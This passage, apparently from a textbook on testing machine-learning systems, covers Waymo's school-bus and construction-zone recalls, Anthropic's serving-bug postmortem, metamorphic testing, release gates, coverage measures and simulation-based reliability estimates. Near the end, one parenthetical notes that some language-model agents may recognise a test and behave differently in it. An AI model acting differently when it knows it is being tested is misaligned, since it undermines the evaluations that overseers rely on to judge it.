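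Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that changing the seed altered individual answers as well as overall scores. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, examined requirements that a developer has in mind but doesn't write into the prompt. Language models met these unwritten requirements about 41% of the time, but prompts that left them out were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed. A developer who tests only the current version can easily assume that the model will keep meeting a requirement it only guessed.

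One remedy is to test the candidates separately under the conditions in which they might differ. This is easy if the developers know that children matter. If they don't, they can at least train several copies and look for inputs that get different answers from different copies, though this won't reveal an error that all the copies make.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had a low overall injury rate but failed repeatedly in an uncommon situation. State laws such as Texas's require drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October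 after a media report. NHTSA's investigators noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and they thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

Waymo gave its own explanation on 10 December, when it recalled 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made it drive on.

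If this explanation is right, the cars' behaviour could change without any change in the roads, because the feature received different predictions than before, a distribution shift inside the vehicle. Waymo did not specify in its report whether it retrained a network or rewrote ordinary code. The release also spread early in the school year, when the cars were meeting school buses again after the summer. Waymo reported an increased rate of such events but did not publish the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from the release.

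Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall therefore formally recorded a repair that Waymo had already made. The company knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, it believed the new software handled such situations better than human drivers, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

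The incidents continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 violations. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. Those five alone do not prove that the correction failed, because the cars received it over 12 days and some of the cars involved may not yet have had it. By late January, however, the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

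The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, described a later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car then prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary and leave the probable cause open.

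In the January incident, the car stayed where it was until a human assistant gave it the wrong answer, so the incident does not look like the defect in the recall. Waymo may have removed the cause it identified while another cause of the same violation remained. This is an inference from one incident, and nobody has shown that it explains the others. But a test of the driving software alone would have missed part of the system, because the assistant's answer determined what the car did.

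On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo reported the correction complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

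The fact that most incidents happened after the correction is good evidence that the problem persisted, but poor evidence of how much the correction helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks by 17 November 2025, whereas NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost another year. Even a much lower rate could produce more incidents over the longer period. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses that the cars met before and after the correction, which NHTSA had requested for each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's citation figure is also weak evidence, because a car can break the law without receiving a citation and few school buses run in the summer.

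### Closed lanes and hand signals

A similar sequence occurred at road works in 2026. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the behaviour to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

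Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. The company started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all of its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California's motor-vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. In November it filed a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles with two generations of its driving system. It had no software remedy yet, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime, which amounts to a smaller operational design domain. Waymo reported no collisions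 or injuries from these events.

These records show that cars entered closed lanes after the June update, but not why. The update may not have covered the kinds of closure the cars met in the autumn, or a later release may have weakened it. Cones, signs and vehicles also differ between sites, so a fix that works at every site known in June can fail at a new one. These explanations call for different remedies, and only Waymo and the regulators have the logs needed to tell which explanations are correct.

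Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed this update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A test with the officer in plain view throughout would not have included the obstruction.

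Little driving involves stopped school buses, closed lanes or officers directing traffic. A fleet can therefore handle them badly and still have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, just as the prototype's 40% miss rate in fog barely affected its average. The injury figures remain valid for injuries, but they provide little information about how well the fleet handles these situations, and even less if they become a larger share of driving.

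### When only the servers change

A system can also deteriorate while its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models complained of worse answers. The company's engineers traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, September 2025).

From 5 August, one bug mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. After one misdirected request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same kind of server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

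The other two bugs affected how the system chose tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model adds one at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the serving software selects from the likely ones. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code.

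The last bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Some steps of the calculation ran at a different numerical precision from others and gave different results for which token was most probable, so the most probable token could drop out of the selection. Anthropic had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the selection code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. They replaced that method with an exact one, which is slightly slower.

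In Alenezi's notation, the weights θ stayed the same, but the execution environment e and the serving part of the code k changed. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so several configurations were in service under one model name at the same time, and evaluating one did not establish how the others behaved. The company's usual evaluations missed the deterioration users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared, which made the faults hard to reproduce.

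## Dynamic testing without a complete specification

A learned component has no complete specification, so testers need other ways to judge its outputs and to choose its inputs.

### Judging an output without knowing the right answer

Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a person has to decide whether an output is right. For the pedestrian detector, the oracle problem is mostly a matter of time. Anyone can see whether a person is in the vehicle's path, but at ten seconds per picture, checking 30,000 takes 83 hours. A chatbot that summarises contracts is harder to test, because many different summaries are acceptable and a lawyer may need half an hour to judge one.

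The most common substitute for a complete specification is a labelled test set. People decide the right answers once, and developers can then check every new version against them with little effort. But the labels can be wrong. Suppose that a detector misclassifies 0.5% of 10,000 pictures, that 1% of the labels are wrong, and that these mistakes are independent. The detector and the labels disagree about roughly 149 pictures, and the detector is right about 100 of them. Once a detector is more accurate than its labels, most of its apparent failures are labelling mistakes.

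Developers can avoid labelling by running several systems on the same input and looking for disagreements. *DeepXplore* (2017) altered pictures until at least one of several similarly trained neural networks made a mistake that the others did not.

Comparing the outputs of several systems misses any mistake that all of them make, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong, and that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so at least one model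 had the right answer to about nine in ten of the questions that the majority got wrong. Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to choose which outputs a person should check, but a majority vote is a poor substitute for that check.

Some requirements restrict the output without fixing a single right answer. For example, the delivery vehicle must never touch a person, and its detector should not lose a person in one video frame and find them again in the next. A program can check both. Checking such safety properties catches some of the worst failures with little effort, but it does not show that the vehicle can make deliveries, since a vehicle that never leaves the depot also satisfies the first requirement.

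### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks how the outputs for related inputs compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

The outputs of the system f should satisfy R_out whenever the inputs satisfy R_in. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester chooses a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both and compares the outputs.

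For the pedestrian detector, one relation might be that making a daylight picture 20% darker should not change the braking decision. The source picture shows a man on a crossing. The detector gives it a score of 0.91, and the vehicle brakes at any score above 0.5. The tester's program multiplies every pixel value by 0.8 and runs the detector again, and the score falls to 0.34. The vehicle would brake for the first picture but not the second, so the test fails. Nobody had to label the picture, and the same program can check a million others overnight.

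A failed test shows that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one. Passing doesn't show that either decision is right, because both may be wrong in the same way. The detector with a cut-off of 1.3 metres would mistake the 1.2-metre child for a litter bin in both pictures and so pass the test.

Testers also have to decide how similar the outputs must be. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) tests systems that combine the sensors of several vehicles. It warns that requiring identical results can cause many false alarms, because the detected positions drift slightly. Comparing braking decisions instead of scores avoids most of these false alarms, but not when a score crosses the braking threshold, for example by moving from 0.51 to 0.49.

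Other relations look just as reasonable but don't hold. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), a study of relations generated by ChatGPT, includes one in which changing the background should not affect object detection. That makes sense for a program that only has to find people, but the delivery vehicle's detector has to find people in the vehicle's path. If the tester pastes the man into a picture of a different street, with pavement where the road was, the right decision changes from braking to driving on. The test then fails a correct detector and passes one that ignores the road. The tester can repair the relation by allowing only backgrounds in which the road covers the same part of the picture.

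Even the darkening relation applies only within the vehicle's operational design domain. If the vehicle is designed to work only in daylight, a changed decision on a picture dark enough to look like night is not evidence of a fault. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) mentions the same risk for programs that work out people's postures. It also found that different relations exposed different errors, so the number of failures found depends on which relations the testers choose.

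Relations can also apply to the whole vehicle. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes one that requires a vehicle to slow down when the tester adds a pedestrian in front of it. This relation needs a condition too, because a vehicle waiting at a red light cannot slow down.

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and 18% of the tests failed on average. In one case, GPT-4 classified a claim about a man performing as neither implied nor contradicted by a text, but classified the same claim as implied by a paraphrase of that text. Labelled data exposed more faults, but the metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled data missed. When the researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, they found many false alarms, mostly because of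 the limits of metamorphic testing on natural language. For example, a synonym that slightly changes the meaning of a sentence can also change the right answer. The false alarms make the 18% an unreliable estimate of how often these models fail.

### From requirements to a release gate

Developers still need to decide whether a version is good enough to release. Without a rule for every input, they can state the requirement in terms of test results. Alenezi calls this an evaluation-led specification and defines it as

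S = (D, {m_j}, {τ_j})

where D is the test data, each m_j is a measure and each τ_j is its threshold. For an early prototype of the delivery vehicle, D might be a collection of recorded encounters and drives. The measures could be the share of pedestrians missed, the number of needless stops per mile and the time needed per image. A configuration meets the specification only if it satisfies every threshold. The choice of test data is therefore part of the requirement.

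Developers measure these quantities on a finite sample, so a bad version may pass by luck. Alenezi's release gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a configuration c, and it is statistically sound at level δ if

Pr(accept | c does not meet S) ≤ δ

Suppose the prototype may miss at most 1% of pedestrians, and the gate uses 1,000 encounters drawn at random from the operational profile. If the gate accepts any version with up to 10 misses, a version whose true miss rate is just above 1% will pass about 58% of the time. To keep this chance below 5%, the gate can allow at most four misses, in which case such a version would pass about 3% of the time.

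The stricter gate also rejects many good versions. A version with a true miss rate of 0.5% fails it more than half the time. With 10,000 encounters, the gate can allow 83 misses at the same level of risk, and that version almost always passes. A larger sample therefore mostly benefits developers whose system is good.

Adding more measures doesn't increase δ, because a bad version violates at least one threshold and still has to pass that check by luck. Repeated attempts do increase the risk of accepting a bad version. If a team submits 20 bad versions, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test on new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the old encounters saves labelling, but the developers gradually adapt the detector to them, and the calculated bound no longer applies.

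### Choosing the inputs

The simplest source of test inputs is held-out data, which the developers keep out of training. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, ask for a verification set produced independently of the training set. The verification set can include cases chosen for a particular purpose. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* likewise requires test data that do not overlap with the training data and that cover the operating conditions sufficiently. Even when the files are separate, their contents can be too similar. If developers randomly split the frames of a single video between training and testing, a pedestrian detector will be tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on, and its test score will be too high.

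Developers can also divide the test data into slices, such as cases with children or fog, and report a result for each, so that a good average does not hide poor performance on one slice.

Combinatorial testing covers combinations of conditions. Suppose the makers of the delivery vehicle distinguish three kinds of weather, three kinds of street, three kinds of pedestrian and three pedestrian speeds. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values. This works well if failures need only two conditions at once. If the vehicle fails to detect pedestrians only when they are fast-moving children in fog, the nine tests may not expose the problem, because they include just nine of the 27 combinations of weather, pedestrian and speed.

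Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. A search program might run an encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, record the smallest distance between them, and change the pedestrian's position and speed slightly. It keeps the variants with the smallest distances and repeats this until the vehicle hits the pedestrian or the time runs out. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) combines this search with metamorphic relations. The program searches for a driving scenario and a change to it, such as an added pedestrian, that together make the vehicle violate one of the relations.

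These methods can vary scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish four levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary language, such as "a child steps out between parked cars", and an abstract scenario expresses that description in a machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a speed of 1 to 4 metres per second for the child and 10 to 25 miles per hour for the vehicle. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

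Engineers can count how many logical scenarios they have tested, but the count depends on how finely they divided the ranges. Even when they have covered every scenario on their list, they don't know how often the vehicle will fail in use.

### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Conventional testers often measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute. They learn little from it about a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* therefore introduced neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small calculating units that make up a network, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If four of six neurons exceed the threshold, the coverage is 67%. Researchers hoped that a test set with higher coverage would exercise more of the network's behaviour and find more faults.

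Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher neuron coverage helps find defects. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks using adversarial attacks, algorithms that make small changes to an input until the network gets it wrong, which they modified to activate more neurons. Higher coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding defects in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. It also tended to make the test pictures less natural.

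Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, though they did not call it useless. The defects in their study were successful attacks, which may differ from the mistakes a detector makes on an ordinary street. Even so, their result removed the main reason for pursuing high coverage.

Surprise adequacy compares a test input with the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarises the idea as preferring test sets that are surprising relative to the training set. One version estimates how likely the neurons' outputs would be if the input came from the training data. Another compares how close these outputs are to those for training examples of the predicted class and of other classes. If an object detector classifies a picture as a litter bin but its neurons respond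 much as they do to pedestrians, the picture is worth testing.

Newer coverage measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading measure based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the testers have run more tests. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers coverage, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, coverage is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last.

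Coverage still has some value as a measure of variety. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined several coverage measures on language models and found that they correctly ranked test sets by how varied their inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations. But inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless random changes did, so high coverage is weak evidence that a test set contains the cases a model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues report better results, including a strong correlation with finding faults, for a measure that ignores neurons and checks which combinations of input features the tests cover.

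Comparing all these measures takes a lot of work because their implementations are scattered and often hard to run. *ADEPT* (Burnham, 2026) provides a common interface for several of them, including neuron coverage and surprise adequacy.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

A test set that is good at exposing mistakes can be very bad at measuring how often they occur. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label. The tester could label between 50 and 200 inputs, 125 on average. For each method, the researchers counted the system's mistakes on the chosen inputs and used the same inputs to estimate its accuracy. The table gives averages for three of the methods.

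| Task and selection method | Mistakes found | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, distance-based surprise | 105 | 73 |
| Classification, neuron coverage | 9 | 14 |
| Classification, random | 16 | 2 |
| Steering, neuron coverage | 66 | 20 |
| Steering, random | 38 | 2 |

In classification, surprise adequacy found more mistakes than any other method and gave the worst estimate of accuracy, because it selects inputs that the network is likely to get wrong. Random selection found few mistakes but estimated accuracy well, because its inputs resembled the rest of the data.

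Zhang and colleagues used neuron coverage to choose test pictures from existing ones. It was worse than random selection at finding mistakes in classification, but better than any other method tested in steering, where the network predicts an angle. The steering result does not contradict the findings of Harel-Canada and colleagues, who used coverage to generate altered pictures instead of choosing existing ones.

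Zhang and colleagues grouped similar mistakes into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault, so the 105 mistakes represent fewer than 105 faults. Surprise adequacy found about ten clusters on average, and random selection found about three. As a check, the researchers retrained networks on part of a cluster. This corrected most of the remaining mistakes in that cluster but far fewer in the others, which suggests that the clusters correspond to different causes.

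Zhao and colleagues call testing to find faults debug testing, and testing to decide whether a system is reliable enough acceptance testing. Acceptance testing depends on the operational profile, while debug testing usually ignores it. They measure reliability as the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, or pfs:

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, Op(x) is the density with which it occurs in use, and I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 otherwise. If engineers draw their scenarios at random from the profile, they can apply the 3/p calculation using scenarios as the unit.

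Most scenario-based testing doesn't sample this way, but engineers can correct for the difference. If logical scenarios divide up the whole operational design domain, then

pfs = Σ θ_i × Op_i

where θ_i is the failure probability within logical scenario i and Op_i is its share of real use. Suppose that the delivery vehicle goes through 1,000 tests in each of three scenarios. It fails once with pedestrians at marked crossings, 10 times with people who step out between parked cars, and 100 times with people who run after a ball. That makes 111 failures in 3,000 tests, or 3.7%. If the three scenarios make up 70%, 25% and 5% of real encounters, the estimated pfs is only

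0.70 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.82%

The estimate depends on accurate shares. The concrete tests within each scenario also have to resemble real use, or the engineers have to reweight them. If a search program picked the hardest cases, their raw failure rate is higher than in real use.

### Scenarios or miles

Scenario-based testing seems bound to be better at finding faults, because it concentrates on difficult situations. Zhao and colleagues show that this is not always true. They treat mile-based testing as drawing concrete scenarios at random from real use, and assume that the vehicle has a single fault, which causes a failure with probability q per scenario. If a test exposes the fault, engineers remove it completely, and otherwise the pfs stays at q. After t random tests, the expected pfs is

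q × (1 − q)^t

With scenario-based testing, the engineers run t_i tests in logical scenario i, each with a probability d_i of exposing the fault. The expected pfs is then

q × ∏ (1 − d_i)^(t_i)

If the fault is equally easy to find in every logical scenario, scenario-based testing is better only if its tests expose the fault more often than random driving does. If the fault occurs in only one of n logical scenarios and each scenario gets the same number of tests, scenario-based testing does better when the faulty scenario makes up much less than 1/n of real use, and mile-based testing does better when it makes up much more.

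Suppose the delivery vehicle has 100 logical scenarios and can be tested at most 1,000 times. Scenario-based testing then allows 10 tests per scenario. The table compares a fault in a rare scenario with a fault in a common one.

| | Rare scenario | Common scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of failure within the scenario | 50% | 1% |
| pfs before testing | 0.05% | 0.2% |
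| Chance that mile-based testing finds the fault | 39% | 86% |
| Chance that scenario-based testing finds the fault | 99.9% | 10% |
| Expected pfs after mile-based testing | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Expected pfs after scenario-based testing | 0.00005% | 0.18% |

When the dangerous scenario is rare, 1,000 random encounters include it only about once, while scenario-based testing includes it 10 times. When it is common, random driving includes it about 200 times, while most scenario-based tests cover situations the vehicle handles correctly. Engineers who suspect a fault in a particular scenario can improve on both methods by testing that scenario more often.

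The model's assumption that repairs are perfect is more realistic for ordinary code than for a learned component, because retraining may fail to remove the fault and may introduce new ones. But imperfect repairs affect both methods, so they are not a general reason to prefer testing by scenarios to testing by miles.

The number of faults testers find is also a poor measure of how much safer the system has become. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, in which more than 60% of the bugs were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 of these prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single "5-year bug" prevents ten times as many. If scenario-based testing finds the 100 rare bugs and mile-based testing finds the one common bug, mile-based testing has improved reliability more, despite finding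 fewer bugs.

Rare bugs can matter if their consequences are severe. A bug that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation will cause about one failure a year in a fleet of 5,000 vehicles running continuously. If that failure kills someone, the bug may deserve more attention than one that only makes a vehicle brake needlessly once every 5 years of operation.

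## Simulation and the gap between simulated and real results

Many of the most important scenarios are too dangerous to stage with real people, so engineers run them in a simulator, a program that computes the vehicle's surroundings and how they change as the vehicle moves. A simulator can repeat a near-collision thousands of times. The results apply to the real vehicle only if it responds to the computed surroundings as it would to real ones.

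### What a simulator computes

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a simulated car that parks itself. In the example scenario, two pedestrians walk out from the parking spaces, and the second, who may be hidden behind the first, steps into the car's path. The simulator uses a map of the car park and the position of everyone in it to compute the picture a camera on the car would take. A learned detector turns the picture into a list of objects, a planner sets the steering and speed, and an emergency-braking function brakes if a pedestrian is too close. A model of the car's physics then computes its new position, and the simulator draws the next picture from there.

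In this loop, one mistake affects everything the car encounters afterwards, which doesn't happen when testers run a detector on stored pictures. The simulator also records where every pedestrian is, so a program can act as the oracle and check whether the car touched anyone. Esen and Liao trained and tested their detector on simulated pictures. This saves labelling, but a detector that does well on such pictures may still fail with a real camera.

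A driving simulation also needs a model of other road users. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) describes four levels of detail. Macroscopic simulation treats traffic as a fluid, and mesoscopic simulation treats it as particles without individual properties. Microscopic simulation gives each road user a speed and a way of behaving, and nanoscopic simulation also models the parts of each vehicle. Macroscopic simulation is good enough for predicting traffic jams, but testing whether a vehicle brakes for a child requires at least the microscopic level.

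As development proceeds, engineers replace simulated parts with real ones. In software-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's software runs on an ordinary computer and everything else is simulated. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the vehicle's own computer, which can reveal that the detector is too slow on it. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives on an empty track while its software receives simulated sensor data. Mixed reality uses the vehicle's real sensors and adds simulated objects, such as a pedestrian, to their data. Each step removes some assumptions, but the tests become slower and more expensive.

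Schütt and colleagues treat the quality of the simulation models, the scenario and the system under test separately. If the delivery vehicle hits a pedestrian in a simulated run, the detector may have missed the pedestrian, which is a fault in the vehicle. But the simulator may also have given the tyres too little grip, or the scenario may have put the pedestrian one metre in front of a vehicle travelling at 25 miles per hour. Even braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need about 9 metres to stop.

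A simulated scenario can be too easy. One measure of how critical a scenario is is the post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Schütt and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as an example of a limit above which a scenario is not critical. If a pedestrian reaches a vehicle's path three seconds after the vehicle has left it, the run provides little evidence about the vehicle's brakes.

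### Estimating rare failures

Suppose that the delivery vehicle fails in one simulated encounter in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. If engineers draw n encounters at random from the operational profile, the share that fail is an estimate of p, and its relative standard error is

√((1 − p) / (n × p)) ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

For a relative error of 10%, the engineers need to see about 100 failures (n × p = 100). Each failure takes a million runs on average, so n is 10⁸. The 3/p rule requires only 3 million runs, but it gives an upper bound on p instead of an estimate, and it applies only if none of the runs fails.

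*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that driving scenarios in CARLA, a popular open-source simulator, took about 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, 1,000 computers would need about two and a half years to complete a hundred million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Engineers draw the encounters from a different distribution q, called the proposal distribution, in which failures are more common. They then correct for this by weighting each failure:

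p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × Op(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

As before, I(x) marks the failures and Op(x) is the operational profile.

Suppose that the vehicle fails only when a child runs out from between parked cars. This happens in one real encounter in 10,000, and the vehicle then fails 1% of the time, which gives p = 10⁻⁶. The engineers suspect that running children are a problem and include one in half of their simulated encounters, so each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 include a running child, and about 100 of those end in failure. The estimate is

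100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

Its relative error is about 10%, the same as with 100 million plain runs.

A bad proposal distribution can make the estimate badly wrong without any warning. Suppose that the vehicle also fails in 1% of encounters with someone pushing a bicycle, and that these make up one real encounter in 1,000. The true failure probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers didn't think of bicycles, so only about 10 of their 20,000 runs include one. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10 fails, in which case the engineers report 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%, although the true value is 11 times higher. If one of the 10 does fail, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 10⁻⁴, nine times too high. The estimator is correct on average, but here it is rarely close. If the proposal distribution left out bicycles altogether, the estimator would be wrong even on average.

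As a check, the engineers can add plain runs from the operational profile. With 300,000 such runs, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure with a bicycle. They also need to know q to calculate the weights. Zhao and colleagues mention that q may be known only approximately, for example when an optimisation program generates the tests, and the weights are then approximate too.

Choosing a good proposal distribution by hand is hard when several road users interact for many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead used machine learning to train simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments, after removing uneventful moments from the training data. When they tested a real car on a track among simulated traffic, evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with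 ordinary traffic. The method reduces the number of runs, but the weights still depend on a model of how people normally drive, so errors in that model remain in the estimate.

### The argument from simulated to real safety

To get from simulated results to a claim about the road, the makers of the delivery vehicle need four premises:

1. The vehicle fails in at most one simulated encounter in a million.
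2. The simulated encounters occur as often as they do in real use, or the weights correct for the difference.
3. The configuration in the simulation is the one that the makers will release.
4. In any given encounter, the real vehicle fails about as often as the simulated one.

The makers can support the first premise with more runs, the second with traffic observations and the third with careful records. The fourth premise, simulation fidelity, is the weakest. Suppose that the simulator draws rain but no drops on the camera lens, and that such drops make the real vehicle miss one pedestrian in 10,000. The real failure probability is then about 100 times the simulated one, and it would still be after a billion simulated runs. Checking the premise directly would require enough real encounters to observe real failures, which the makers used simulation to avoid. (Systems that can recognise a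 test, such as some language-model agents, may also behave differently in one.)

### Two simulators, different failures

If simulators matched reality, they would also agree with each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene of a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous scenarios, and produced 400 in each simulator. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones, so the two simulators seemed to agree.

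The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator. Of the 229 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan, only 78 were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. Of the 236 scenarios that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212 were also unsafe in PreScan. A car speed of at least 72 kilometres per hour was the only condition that consistently predicted failure in both simulators.

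Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers connected the programs. About 20% of the messages from Pro-SiVIC to the warning system were lost, so the researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result. The pedestrians also looked and ran differently between the simulators. The study didn't use a real car, so it can't show which simulator was closer to reality, but at least one must have been wrong about many of these scenarios.

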